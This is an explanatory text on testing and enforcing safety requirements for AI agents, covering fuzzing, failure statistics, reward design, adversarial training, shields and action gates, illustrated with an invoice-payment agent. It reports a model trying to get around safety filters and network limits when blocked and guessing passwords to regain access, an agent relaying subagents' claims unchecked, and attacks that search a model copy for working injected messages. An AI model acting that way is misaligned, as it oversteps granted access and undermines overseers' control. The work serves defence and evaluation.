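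A related model can still be a useful checker. Before publishing the system card, Anthropic asked Claude Mythos 5 to compare a draft of one section with the company's internal discussions. The model pointed out that the draft left out how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other agents. Early measurements suggested that Opus 5 can pass on those agents' claims without verifying them. A second copy of a model may catch many errors, but a company has to measure how often both copies fail together rather than just multiply their error rates. A different kind of check, such as a phone call to the number on file, is more likely to fail independently.

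### When the opponent can see the agent's random choices

A language model usually picks its words at random, so it is natural to model its choices as probabilistic, and the company can estimate the probabilities by running the agent repeatedly. But an estimate that is accurate on average can be wrong in the states that matter most.

When Anthropic monitored its own use of Opus 5 and earlier versions of it, the model tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the responses checked. These attempts happened when something blocked the model's task, rather than at random. In one evaluation, an early version accidentally lost its login to a service, guessed common passwords and eventually found another way in. If the invoice agent chooses the forbidden plain payment in 2% of cases overall, the company should also measure how often it does so after several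 keyed payments have failed. If that rate is much higher, the designer should assume that the agent will find any forbidden action still open to it.

Random choices can also protect the agent, but only if the opponent has to act before seeing them. Suppose the agent can send a payment over either of two connections, and an attacker can block one at a time. If the attacker sees the agent's choice first, every attempt fails. If both choose at the same moment, the agent can pick a connection at random each time. Each attempt then gets through with probability 1/2, and at least one of ten attempts gets through with probability 99.9%.

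In a game where the players take turns and see every earlier move, the agent gains nothing by choosing at random, because the average result of several actions is never better than the result of the best one. When the players choose at the same time, a deterministic rule may be worthless, since an attacker who knows the rule can predict the agent's choice. A model of the agent and its attacker therefore has to specify what each player sees and when.

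The calculation of repeated attacks also changes if the attacker has a copy of the model, because they can test messages in private and send only one that works. If the model always picks the most likely word and the attacker can reproduce the rest of its input, a message that works on the copy should also work on the real agent. If each message independently has a 2% chance of working, the search takes 50 attempts on average, and the company sees only the last message. Random sampling makes the result less certain, but the attacker can still search for a message with a high success rate. The attacker may not need the same model. In Anthropic's coding test, the attacking program had practised on earlier models before it attacked Opus 5.

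A company can use hidden random choices against fraud as well. Suppose it audits a tenth of all invoices. A dishonest supplier that learns the selection in advance can cheat on the others without risk. If the company draws the sample only after the invoices have arrived, it has a 10% chance of catching each false one, and an 88% chance of catching at least one of 20.

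## Test a policy against the chosen requirement

No one can list in advance what a language model will do in every state it may reach, so a company usually has to run the agent to find out. The guarantee the company wants determines what it can learn from a run, because the same run may disprove one guarantee and be irrelevant to another.

### What counts as evidence

| Requirement | Evidence against it | Evidence for it |
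|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | One run reaches a fail state. | Tests cover every outcome the policy can meet, and none leads to a fail state. |
| Strong | One run ends without reaching the goal, or returns to an earlier state. | Tests cover every outcome, and every run reaches the goal without a loop. |
| Strong-cyclic | The agent can reach a state with no way back to the goal. | A path leads to the goal from every state the agent can reach. |
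| Probability limit | Failures are too frequent for chance to explain. | Enough representative runs contain few failures or none. |

The first failed keyed payment proves that policy A isn't strong, because it leaves the invoice open again. But even fifty failures in a row wouldn't disprove a strong-cyclic guarantee, because the next attempt might still succeed. They would only show that the estimated success rate of 90% is wrong. To refute the guarantee, the tester has to find a reachable state from which the policy can't reach the goal, for instance by learning that the supplier has closed its account.

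A single failure doesn't refute a probability limit either. The tester has to count failures in runs that resemble the agent's ordinary work.

An opponent can make rare outcomes happen more often than they ordinarily would. Policy B has about a 90% chance of never paying twice in 100 ordinary runs, but an opponent could make it pay twice on the first run. A tester who cares about the worst case therefore has to search for bad outcomes instead of waiting for them.

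### Find the decision behind a failure

*Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to search for failures and trace them to particular decisions. It begins with fuzzing, a technique that feeds a program many varied inputs to make it fail. The policy chooses each action, and the fuzzer chooses the outcome. To do this, the fuzzer estimates how far each possible next state is from a fail state and picks the closest. If a truck must not reach position 100, for example, the estimate at position 93 is 7. If several states are equally close, the fuzzer looks further ahead until it can break the tie, finds a fail state or has nothing left to explore.

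Once the fuzzer has found a failing run, the program uses the algorithms for detecting unsafe states to check whether another policy would have been certain to avoid failure from each state in the run. If so, Jain and colleagues call the state a bug. A car that accelerates towards a wall has a bug, but a car that another object hits may not. A state can be a bug even if the policy's choice there was correct. For example, if the car turned a corner 27 steps before it accelerated towards the wall, the state at the corner is also a bug, because a better policy could have avoided the crash from there.

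The last step therefore looks for the fault, the decision after which the agent could no longer be sure of avoiding failure. The program works backwards along the run, reusing its results for later states. Any failing run that starts outside the unsafe states contains at least one fault, because it must enter them at some point. It can contain several if a lucky outcome brings the agent back out.

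Now suppose a colleague put the invoice into the batch before the agent received it. The run starts in the state "in batch", the agent waits, and the bank pays twice, as before. But this time no policy could have ruled out the duplicate, so the agent is not at fault and retraining it wouldn't help. The company has to stop people from submitting invoices to the batch.

This way of assigning fault relies on worst-case reasoning and shares its weakness. If the bank sometimes loses keys and the agent can only pay, "open" is itself unsafe. Policy B's plain payment then doesn't count as a fault, even though it is nine times as likely to cause a duplicate as policy A's repeated keyed payments.

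Jain and colleagues tested small neural networks on tasks such as sliding tiles, following a car, and stopping a truck before the end of a line when its brakes may fail. For the networks they trained, they chose the best-performing policy that was still unsafe. They ran each version of the fuzzer 1,000 times per problem. When outcomes were nondeterministic, guided search generally found many more failing runs than random choice, especially with unlimited lookahead, though that was also the slowest version. No version found a failing run in the block-stacking problems, but those policies may still be unsafe.

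Deciding whether a state was a bug usually took a fraction of a second. In 86% of the failing runs, the program found at least one fault, and nearly always exactly one. In the rest, either the run started in an unsafe state or the search didn't finish.

They also limited the alternative policy to one or two differences from the original in any run, to test whether a small change would have been enough. Policy B passes with a single change, because it can hand the invoice over. If it couldn't, it would have to repeat the keyed payment, and each repetition would count as another change. No fixed number of changes would then be enough, even though replacing one rule would fix the policy. In the experiments, these restricted searches missed many bugs and were no faster at finding the rest.

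More elaborate fuzzing doesn't necessarily find more failures. MDPFuzz, a fuzzer published in 2022, varies the starting state and favours runs that visit unfamiliar states. In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) found serious errors in the original program, including one that saved the final states of runs instead of their starting states. They rebuilt the program and tested it on seven tasks. In most cases, a simpler version that ignored familiarity found more failures.

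To test an agent against a human attacker, the tester needs a search that responds to the agent's actions. *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a second AI agent that adapts its messages to what the tested agent has just done. The paper runs each scenario with no attack, with hostile messages only, and with both hostile messages and hostile tool results. A program checks the tool calls and the final state of the environment to decide whether harm occurred, because the agent's own account may be wrong. Most of the combined attacks succeeded. A successful attack proves that the agent has a weakness, but if the search fails, the agent may still have one that this attacker didn't find.

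### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose each run fails independently with probability p. The probability that n runs contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support a failure rate below 0.001 with 95% confidence, we need enough runs that a policy with a rate of 0.001 would have at most a 5% chance of a clean record:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

The tester therefore needs 2,995 clean runs. A convenient approximation is that n clean runs support a failure rate below 3/n.

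| Runs without a failure | Failure rate they rule out with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% or more |
| 50 | 5.8% or more |
| 2,995 | 0.1% or more |
| 299,572 | 0.001% or more |

Ordinary practice uses far fewer runs than the lower rows require. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 10 to 50 runs per task as typical and requires safety-critical tasks to pass every one. This is a sensible way to catch frequent failures, but policy B would still have a 95% chance of passing all 50 runs.

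A good policy can also fail a strict test. One with a failure rate of 0.0005, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 runs without a failure. At a tenth of the limit, the chance is still only 74%. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) therefore recommends that testers limit the risks of accepting a bad system and rejecting a good one before they choose the number of tests. Some results don't justify either accepting or rejecting a policy, and *AgentAssay* (2026) gives these a third verdict, "inconclusive". In its example, an agent had to succeed at least 85% of the time, but after 50 runs the lower end of the confidence interval for its success rate was 78.9%.

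Extending a test only after a failure raises the chance that a policy passes. A plan that allows one failure from the outset needs about 4,740 runs, and a policy with a failure rate of 0.001 passes it 5% of the time. If the tester instead stops after 2,995 clean runs and extends the test to 4,740 only when there has been one failure, the same policy passes 7.6% of the time, because it can pass at either point.

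*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that remains valid however often the developer checks the results, but it bounds a different quantity, the probability that the next run will reveal a kind of failure not yet seen in testing. An estimate from 1953 divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of runs, so four such kinds in 1,000 runs would give 0.4%. The new method computes an upper bound after every run. All of these bounds hold at once with the chosen confidence, so the developer can stop as soon as one is low enough. The method assumes that the developer can deal with failures that have already appeared. It also doesn't account for severity, so even when the bound is very low, the unseen failures may include one that would empty the account.

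### Runs that resemble real use

All these calculations require runs that represent ordinary use. Suppose 1% of invoices are in a foreign currency. On each run, the agent has a 10% chance of paying a foreign invoice twice, and it never makes a mistake on the others. Its overall duplicate rate is 0.001. If the company tests 3,000 different invoices, the agent has a 5% chance of making no duplicate payments. If it tests 100 invoices 30 times each, the chance is 38%, mainly because the sample often contains no foreign invoice. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) explains that extra runs of the same tasks reduce uncertainty about those tasks, but not about tasks outside the sample. Extra runs also can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

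A company with unrepresentative tests can re-weight them, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* suggests. Suppose it tested 500 foreign and 500 domestic invoices and found 50 duplicates among the foreign ones and none among the domestic ones. The raw failure rate is 5%. If foreign invoices make up 1% of real work, the re-weighted estimate is 0.01 × 10%, or 0.1%. This is a much better estimate than 5%, but the tests don't establish 0.1% as an upper limit, because domestic invoices are 99% of the work and 500 clean runs rule out only domestic failure rates of 0.6% or more.

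When an attack takes several steps, what a clean record means depends on how much progress the attacker loses after a failed attempt. Suppose a fraudster must first get the agent to change a supplier's bank account and then get it to pay, and each attempt at either step succeeds with probability 1%. If every failure sends the fraudster back to the start, 100 attempts give about a 1% chance of completing both steps. If the changed account stays on file, the chance is 26%.

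Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, calculate how much such a record proves. In their example, a dangerous task has four steps, and an agent has failed all ten tests of each step from a prepared starting point. They want 97.5% confidence that the agent's probability of completing the task is at most 1%. The record supports this for up to 169 attempts if each failure erases all progress, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

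Their bound also requires the success rate measured for each step to be an upper limit whatever has happened before. A limit on the average isn't enough. If a filter is down on 1% of days, and attempts always succeed on those days and fail on all others, each step has an average success rate of 1%. A fraudster who makes two attempts on the same day would complete both with probability 1%, rather than the 0.01% expected if the steps were independent.

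### Force the rare outcomes

Fault injection reaches rare branches in far fewer runs than ordinary testing. The tester replaces the bank with a simulator and chooses the result of each request. Four runs cover the whole graph of policy C. Three of them succeed on the first, second and third attempts respectively, and the fourth fails three times and ends in a handover. The handover happens once in a thousand invoices, so ordinary testing would need 2,995 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

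If policy C is ordinary software that always follows its rules, and the list of outcomes is complete, these four runs prove that it never pays twice and always finishes within four actions. They don't measure how often each branch occurs. A quarter of the runs end in a handover because the test plan forced those outcomes, so that fraction doesn't estimate how often handovers would happen with the bank.

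A tester needs to run each branch repeatedly because a language model's choices vary. Suppose the model is meant to follow policy C, but after three failures it makes a plain payment 5% of the time. On average, this happens once in 20,000 invoices in ordinary use, but once in 20 runs if the tester forces three failures every time. The company can then multiply the 5% by how often three failures occur in the bank's records to get 0.00005 per invoice. If an outage makes three failures twenty times as common, the company can update the result without testing the agent again.

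The tester also has to inject the right fault. The published procedure in *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) simulates a timeout by returning an error message without running the tool, so retrying is always harmless. A bank may make the payment and then lose the reply, and the tester has to simulate this case too. An agent that repeats plain payments would pass the first test but fail the second.

ReliabilityBench tested agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both well behind current models, on 20 tasks such as booking flights and handling returns, with faults in roughly 15% to 20% of tool calls. In separate tests of each kind of fault, agents succeeded in 98.75% of runs with timeouts, 97.5% with incomplete responses and 93.75% with rate limits, where a service refuses requests that arrive too quickly. Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most damage, and reports that some agents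 gave up instead of waiting. But each figure comes from 80 runs, so agents failed once with timeouts and five times with rate limits.

The benchmark judges success by the final state, which is better than relying on the agent's own report but can still miss side effects. One sample task checks whether the right passenger has a confirmed seat on the cheapest flight, so an agent that also booked another flight would pass. Passing is therefore evidence that the agent meets the goal requirement, but not that it meets the avoidance requirement.

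### Succeed once or succeed every time

Researchers often run an AI agent several times on the same task and report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs, the usual estimate of pass^k for that task is the share of all groups of k runs that contain only successes. With 18 successes in 20 runs, the estimate of pass^2 is (18 × 17)/(20 × 19), or 80.5%. Researchers then average the estimates over tasks.

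Pass@k is evidence for a weak policy, since one success shows that some sequence of outcomes leads to the goal. It predicts the benefit of retrying only if the agent can recognise a failure and the failure leaves nothing behind. Benchmarks reset their databases between runs, but a real payment made in a failed attempt is still there when the agent retries. Some failures are also hard to detect. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes a small model that handled airline requests and could break the airline's rules without triggering an error. It succeeded on 29.6% of single runs but completed only 8.0% of tasks in all five runs, and an operator had no signal showing which runs to retry.

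Pass^k measures how often an agent succeeds on all k repetitions of a task, averaged over tasks, so it is relevant to a probabilistic guarantee for k repetitions. It can differ greatly between agents with similar average success. An agent that succeeds half the time on each of two tasks has a pass^2 of 25%. A second agent that always succeeds on one task and always fails on the other has the same 50% average success, but its pass^2 is 50%. The second agent is easier to deploy, because a company can give it only the task it can do.

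*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) presents Thinkingbox, the largest of these tests. It has 507 business tasks, such as refunds and insurance claims, and each model attempted every task 20 times. A run passes only if the model makes all the required changes to the company's records and no others, so the score covers some avoidance requirements as well as the goal.

| Model | Average success | Any of 20 runs | All 20 runs |
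|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | not given here | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | not given here | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.4% | 10.9% |

Claude Opus 5 leads Kimi-K3 by 9 percentage points in average success rate and by 30 in the share of tasks completed in all 20 runs. If Opus 5 had the same 66.5% chance of success on every task, it would complete a task 20 times in a row only 0.03% of the time, so its failures are concentrated in certain tasks. For one task chosen in advance, 20 successes in a row support only the conclusion that the failure rate is below 14%. A task that the model fails 5% of the time has a 36% chance of a perfect record, so a company that selects tasks by their records will include some that the model completed every time by luck.

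Other tests show similar gaps. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), agents passed 24 tasks in at least one of five runs but only 12 in all five. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent built on GPT-5 completed about 78% of computer tasks in at least one of ten runs and about 36% in all ten.

In the same study, removing the randomness from a model's word choices made one model less reliable and two more reliable, but none became fully consistent. Clearer instructions helped more. With GPT-5, the share of tasks completed in all three runs rose from 45% to 58% when the instructions stated exactly what counted as success. Some apparent randomness therefore comes from an agent interpreting unclear instructions in different reasonable ways, and a company can remove it by writing a better specification.

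### Measure how an agent fails

Success rates leave out much of what a company needs to know about failures. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve measures in four groups.

| Group | What it measures | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | whether repeated runs have similar results, actions and costs | whether a few runs can predict the next one |
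| Robustness | how much success falls with tool faults, changed data formats or rephrased requests | the goal requirement on branches that ordinary tests seldom reach |
| Predictability | whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success | whether the agent can tell when to hand a task over |
| Safety | how often the agent breaks a rule, and how badly | avoidance and limits on the probability of harm |

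A bad agent can get a high consistency score. One measure of consistency is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36, while one that fails every time, such as an invoice agent that always pays twice, scores 1.

One study tested 15 models, released over about two years up to mid-2026, on 165 general research tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. Each model ran every task five times, and further tests rephrased the requests or injected faults with probability 0.2. Overall reliability improved only slightly over those two years, though accuracy rose substantially. Most models handled the injected faults well but were still sensitive to rephrased requests. The models' confidence became better calibrated, but on the research tasks it didn't become better at distinguishing successes from failures. Smaller models were often at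 least as consistent as larger ones.

In *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), by contrast, the stronger of two models was also more consistent at diagnosing software failures. It solved only 2 to 7 percentage points more cases at least once in three runs, but the share of cases it solved in some runs and not others was 7% to 8%, compared with 32% to 36% for the weaker model. The comparison covers two models and one kind of work. Together, the results suggest that a company shouldn't assume a more capable model is either more or less consistent, and should measure consistency on its own tasks.

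Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score because an average could hide catastrophes that happen in 1% of runs. In the customer-service tasks, recent models broke fewer rules, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. However, another language model judged each run, and the tests included no deliberate attacks. Five runs of 26 tasks also make only 130 runs, so even a result with no violations would rule out only violation rates of 2.3% or more. The evidence is weaker still because the runs repeat the same tasks. Policy B, which makes one duplicate in a thousand runs, would have an 88% chance of showing no violations in 130 runs.

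## Train an agent to meet the requirement and enforce it at run time

A company whose agent fails its tests can train the agent further or put a gate between the agent and its tools. A gate is a program that checks each proposed action and blocks any that would break a rule. Training changes how often the agent makes bad choices but rarely eliminates them. A correct gate can block every action that would break a rule, but it can't make the agent finish its work.

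### Choose what to reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earned more. The designer has to express the requirement as a reward. Suppose a correct payment adds 1 to the reward, each keyed attempt subtracts 0.01, a double payment subtracts c, and handing the invoice over adds nothing.

| Policy | Expected reward | Reward in the worst case | Probability of paying twice |
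|---|---|---|---|
| A: repeat the keyed payment | 0.9889 | no lower limit | 0 |
| B: plain payment | 0.999 − 0.001c | −c | 0.001 |
| C: three keyed payments, then hand over | 0.9879 | −0.03 | 0 |
| Hand over at once | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Policies B and C both pay correctly 99.9% of the time, so their expected rewards differ only in their average penalties. Policy C makes 1.11 attempts on average, for a penalty of 0.0111. Policy B loses c once in a thousand invoices, for an average penalty of 0.001c. Policy B therefore has the higher expected reward whenever c is below 11.1, even though only B can pay an invoice twice.

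An agent that is free to learn any policy will choose between A and B, because A earns slightly more than C. It switches from B to A when the penalty c passes 10.1. If only one plain payment in 10,000 went through twice, it would switch at about 110, so a rarer failure needs a larger penalty to deter it. A penalty below the switching point is appropriate if it is the true cost of a duplicate, because B is then the better policy. But if the company wanted to prohibit duplicates, that penalty is too small, even if it looked large to the designer.

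In a constrained MDP, the agent maximises expected reward, here without c, subject to a separate limit on the probability of failure. If the limit is one duplicate in 10,000 invoices, the agent can make a plain payment at the first attempt on a randomly chosen tenth of the invoices and follow policy A on the rest. Policy D, which makes a plain payment only after one keyed payment has failed, carries the same risk and earns the same expected reward, 0.9899.

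No fixed penalty reliably produces either of these policies. B earns more when the penalty is below the switching point, A earns more when it is above, and they all earn the same at that point. Training programs therefore usually adjust the penalty, raising it while the measured risk is above the limit and lowering it when the risk is below. Ray (2026) proves a related result for gates in *What Can Be Enforced?*: in a finite model with a single risk limit, the best gate can choose at random between at most two fixed rules at the start of each run.

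Training on worst-case reward has a different defect, which is that the agent never pays an invoice. An opponent can make every keyed payment fail, so in the worst case attempts only lower the reward, and handing over at once earns 0.03 more reward than policy C. Adding a penalty for each handover wouldn't help, because policy C also incurs that penalty in its worst case.

It is better to apply the worst case only to the prohibition. *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning* (Cascioli, Jain and colleagues) describes this as the designer's ideal, which is to find the policy with the best chance of reaching the goal, or the lowest cost, among those that can never fail. In the invoice example, once the designer removes the plain payment, policy A has the highest expected reward whatever the value of c. Real domains are often too large to solve exactly, so designers train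 with a penalty and deal with the remaining violations afterwards.

### What the training environment must contain

An agent can't learn from a penalty it never receives. If it makes 1,000 plain payments during training, there is a 37% chance that none of them is duplicated. Policy B then looks perfect, even if the penalty for a duplicate is a million.

The designer could make duplicates more common in the simulator, as testers do to force rare outcomes, but frequencies that are harmless in a test can change what an agent learns. If a tenth of simulated plain payments go through twice, policy B earns at most 0.9, and the agent prefers policy A without any penalty, which suits a prohibition. If the simulator instead makes 90% of keyed payments fail, policy A also earns only 0.9, and the penalty needed to deter plain payments rises from 10 to 99.

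If the requirement limits a probability, events in the simulator therefore have to occur at realistic frequencies, or the training program has to correct for the difference. For example, if duplicates are 100 times too common in the simulator, each one should count for a hundredth as much.

An agent can learn to retry only if its training runs are long enough for it to do so. If every run ends after the first payment request, a keyed payment earns 0.9 − 0.01 = 0.89 on average, and the agent prefers the plain payment until c reaches 109. The simulator should also include some permanent failures, such as a closed supplier account, because an agent that has met only temporary failures has no reason to learn when to stop retrying.

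A guarantee against attackers requires training the agent against an opponent that changes its methods as the agent improves. If the attacks stay the same, the agent may learn to recognise those attacks and little else.

### Train the agent and its attacker together

In *AgentSafeEvo*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, against each other as attacker and defender. The attacker writes a task, including the user's request, the tool descriptions and the text the tools return. The defender attempts the task several times, and a larger model judges each run. The defender gets 1 for a safe run and −1 for an unsafe one. It gets another 1 if it does the legitimate part of the task, and −1 if it does not. When the whole request is harmful, refusing counts as doing the legitimate part. The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's average reward.

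Wang and colleagues also trained a defender against a fixed attacker to see whether it mattered that the attacker adapted. The table shows how each version did on two safety benchmarks and on ALFWorld, a test of household tasks without attacks.

| Training | Successful attacks, Agent-SafetyBench | Successful attacks, AgentDojo | Tasks done under attack, AgentDojo | Tasks done, ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
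| None | 49.1% | 22.2% | 53.6% | 30.3% |
| Fixed attacker | 31.0% | 6.7% | 61.4% | 30.9% |
| Adapting attacker | 17.8% | 6.2% | 66.5% | 43.7% |

The adapting attacker helped on both safety benchmarks, though it made little difference against AgentDojo attacks. Part of the gain came from another change, which gave more weight to tasks where the defender's runs had mixed results. Without that weighting, attacks on Agent-SafetyBench succeeded 22.9% of the time. When the weighting applied only to the attacker's training, the rate fell to 14.1%, the lowest of any version. But that version was not the most useful, as its defender completed only 29.1% of the ALFWorld tasks.

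The final attacker still succeeded in 49.8% of its attempts against the final defender, down from 92.6% against the untrained model. This is a large improvement but far from a worst-case guarantee. Training against an opponent improves a policy against that opponent, whereas a strong policy has to withstand every opponent.

Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ToolHazard*, put more effort into the environment. Language models wrote small working programs that simulate services with their own data, tools and rules. An attacking agent then found places where an outsider could leave text that the tested agent would later read. It could adapt its attacks to the environment but was limited to six fixed types. For each task, other generated programs checked the final state and scored whether the tested agent had done the user's task and whether it had done the attacker's. The reward was the first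 score minus the second.

Training used 60 of these environments, and the main test used 28 others. With Qwen3-8B, the rate of successful attacks fell from 36.1% to 18.1%, while the share of the user's work completed rose from 67.6% to 75.9%. On AgentDojo, which other researchers had built, the rate of successful attacks fell from 29.2% to 18.3%. The hostile environments were needed because training a smaller model only on successful runs in harmless ones raised task completion from 38% to 67%, but also raised the rate of successful attacks from 25% to 30%. This may be because an agent that learns to follow instructions better also follows an attacker's instructions better.

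Under both reward schemes, a run that does the user's work but also something harmful scores 0, the same as a run that does nothing. In *AgentSafeEvo*, an agent that completes every task but acts unsafely in 5% of runs averages 1.9 points. An agent that is always safe but leaves 6% of the work undone averages 1.88, so training would favour the unsafe agent. For an agent that moves money, the designer would need a much larger penalty for unsafe runs, or a separate limit on how often they can occur.

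Checking only the final state is another weakness. An agent that pays a fraudster and then recovers the money has broken the rule but ends in an acceptable state. A program can catch this if the state also records that the payment happened. Mou and colleagues add that their environments may lack rare failures found in real systems, and that their results do not estimate the risk in actual use.

### Repair single decisions

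When testing traces a failure to one decision, retraining the whole policy may be unnecessary and may spoil good choices. Cascioli and colleagues instead change the policy as little as possible. Their policies consist of about 20 small decision trees. Each tree sorts the current state into a leaf that holds a score for every action, and the agent takes the action with the highest total across the trees. To repair a fault, an optimisation program finds the smallest change to these scores that makes the agent choose a different action in the state where the fault occurs.

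The method runs in a loop. A fuzzer searches for failing runs, an analysis finds the faults in them, the optimisation program repairs the faults, and the search starts again with the new policy. All earlier repairs stay in force. When the search finds no more faults, a verifier tries to prove that no failing runs remain. In a finite domain where a safe policy exists, the loop would always end by finding one, given unlimited time and memory.

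A repair also changes what the policy does in other states that share a leaf with the faulty state, so it can remove faults that nobody has found. In a logistics problem based on work at Airbus, the original policy could fail from every starting state. After 2,574 repairs, the verifier proved the new policy safe, and the share of runs reaching the goal rose from 69% to 100%. Adding a separate exception for each of the same 2,574 states left the policy unsafe from every starting state. The verifier proved the final policy safe in six of the 21 problems reported. It ran out of time or memory on most of the others, although their measured failure rates had usually fallen.

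The repairs generally did not reduce how often the policy reached its goal, except in block stacking. In one version of that problem, the original policy was unsafe from 1.3% of starting states and reached the goal in 92% of runs. The repaired policy was safe from every starting state but reached the goal in only 37% of runs, because it looped. In three other problems, the policy never reached the goal, before or after the repair.

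This can happen because a repair only requires a different action in the faulty state. Suppose policy B's second choice in "open" is to check the bank balance. Repairing the plain payment would then produce an agent that checks its balance forever and never pays. After each repair, a designer should check that the agent can still reach the goal.

### Shields

A shield enforces a prohibition whatever the agent has learned. A program computes the unsafe states from a model of the environment, and the shield blocks every action that could lead from a safe state into an unsafe one. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) place the shield either before the agent's choice, where it lists the permitted actions, or after it, where it replaces a forbidden action with a permitted one.

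The shield stops the invoice agent from making the plain payment or submitting an invoice to the overnight batch. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before the edge. A rule that blocked only the last step would come too late for both the batch and the car.

A shield can also protect the agent during training. The agent can explore any permitted action, and the size of the penalty for a double payment no longer matters because the agent never makes one. The shield doesn't have to model the agent, so a company can keep it when it replaces the language model. The shield can also leave out parts of the environment that the rule doesn't depend on. Whether the agent might pay invoice 7 twice depends only on invoice 7, so an agent with 30 invoices can use 30 shields of four states each instead of one with 4³⁰ states.

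The guarantee depends on the model of the environment. Alshiekh and colleagues require this model to be conservative, meaning that it allows for everything the real environment can do. If the model leaves out the fact that the bank's keys expire, the shield will permit a late retry that pays twice. But each unlikely outcome the designer adds to the model can make the shield block more actions.

### Shields for a limited risk

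A company that accepts a small risk needs a shield that measures risk. The simplest version evaluates each decision separately. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a shield that permits an action if the agent, choosing as safely as possible afterwards, would have a high enough probability of staying safe for a set number of steps. If no action qualifies, the shield permits the safest action and any that are nearly as safe, so the agent always has an action to take.

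This shield does not account for the risks that the agent has already taken. Suppose it permits any action with a risk of at most 1 in 1,000. It permits each plain payment because the agent could use only keyed payments from then on. But if the agent makes a plain payment for each of 1,000 invoices, it has a 63% chance of making at least one duplicate.

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) solves this by adding to each state a number for the highest risk the agent may still take from there. This number can never be lower than the smallest risk achievable from that state. If the company allows a 1% chance of any duplicate over the whole batch, the agent starts with 0.01. A plain payment uses up about 0.001, so after ten of them the shield permits only keyed payments.

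A classical shield, which enforces a strict prohibition, never interferes with a policy that already obeys the rule. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield, even one that remembers the past, can enforce every probability limit without sometimes interfering with a policy that already meets the limit.

To see why, suppose half of all invoices come from supplier X and half from supplier Y, and the company accepts a risk of 1 in 2,000 per invoice. An agent may then use plain payments for X alone or for Y alone, since 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0005, but using them for both would double the risk and exceed the limit. When an invoice from X arrives, the shield can check the proposed plain payment but not what the agent would have done with an invoice from Y. If it permits plain payments for both suppliers, it can't enforce the limit. If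 it blocks them for either supplier, it interferes with an agent that uses them only for that supplier and so stays within the limit.

A designer therefore has to decide in advance where the agent may take its risks. Heck and colleagues build shields that learn this from records of the agent's decisions. These shields keep the guarantee and permit more as the records grow, but they may need very large records to permit much. In experiments, their cautious shield without such records permitted the same actions as one that forbids all avoidable risk.

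The probabilities are often uncertain too. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding* learns a range for each probability and can use either the worst or the best values in it. With the ranges given earlier for the bank that loses keys, the risk of repeating the keyed payment is 0.000625 in the worst case and about 0.00005 in the best. If the limit is 0.0005, a shield that uses the worst values blocks keyed payments, while one that uses the best values permits them. Using the worst values keeps the risk within the limit as long as the ranges are right, but it also stops the agent from gathering the data that would narrow them. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a shield built from a simplified robust MDP keeps the agent within its limit for all the probabilities the model allows.

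### What a gate can enforce

Many gates for language model agents have no model of the environment. They compare each proposed action with a list of rules and the record of earlier actions. Ray finds that when actions are irreversible, such a gate can enforce only safety properties if it must never interfere with an agent that obeys the rules. The gate's memory must also be able to track whether the actions so far are still acceptable. For example, a gate can enforce a daily limit on payments to each supplier, a rule that the agent must log in before it reads any records, or a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws permission.

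The gate can't enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". If it permits the payment, the agent may never confirm it, and the gate can't reverse the payment. If it blocks the payment, it also stops agents that would have confirmed. The gate could hold back every other action until the agent confirms, but it can't make the agent confirm.

Adding a deadline to a goal turns it into a safety property, but a gate that only blocks actions can't enforce "pay by Friday" because it can't stop the deadline from passing. Another program has to act when time runs out, for example by handing the invoice to a person.

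Rules about meaning are harder to enforce. Enforcing "never send personal data to an outsider" requires something that recognises personal data, usually another language model, which makes mistakes. Ray tested 23 such judges on 97 legitimate tasks and 35 attack goals. When the target was to miss at most 5% of violations, the only certified setting for every judge was to block everything. This is weak evidence about the judges, because each setting was based on 17 or 18 violations, and the method needs at least 19 to certify a 5% miss rate even for a judge that misses none. At a target of 10%, one judge qualified, at a setting that blocked 78% of the legitimate tasks.

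### Blocking changes what the agent does next

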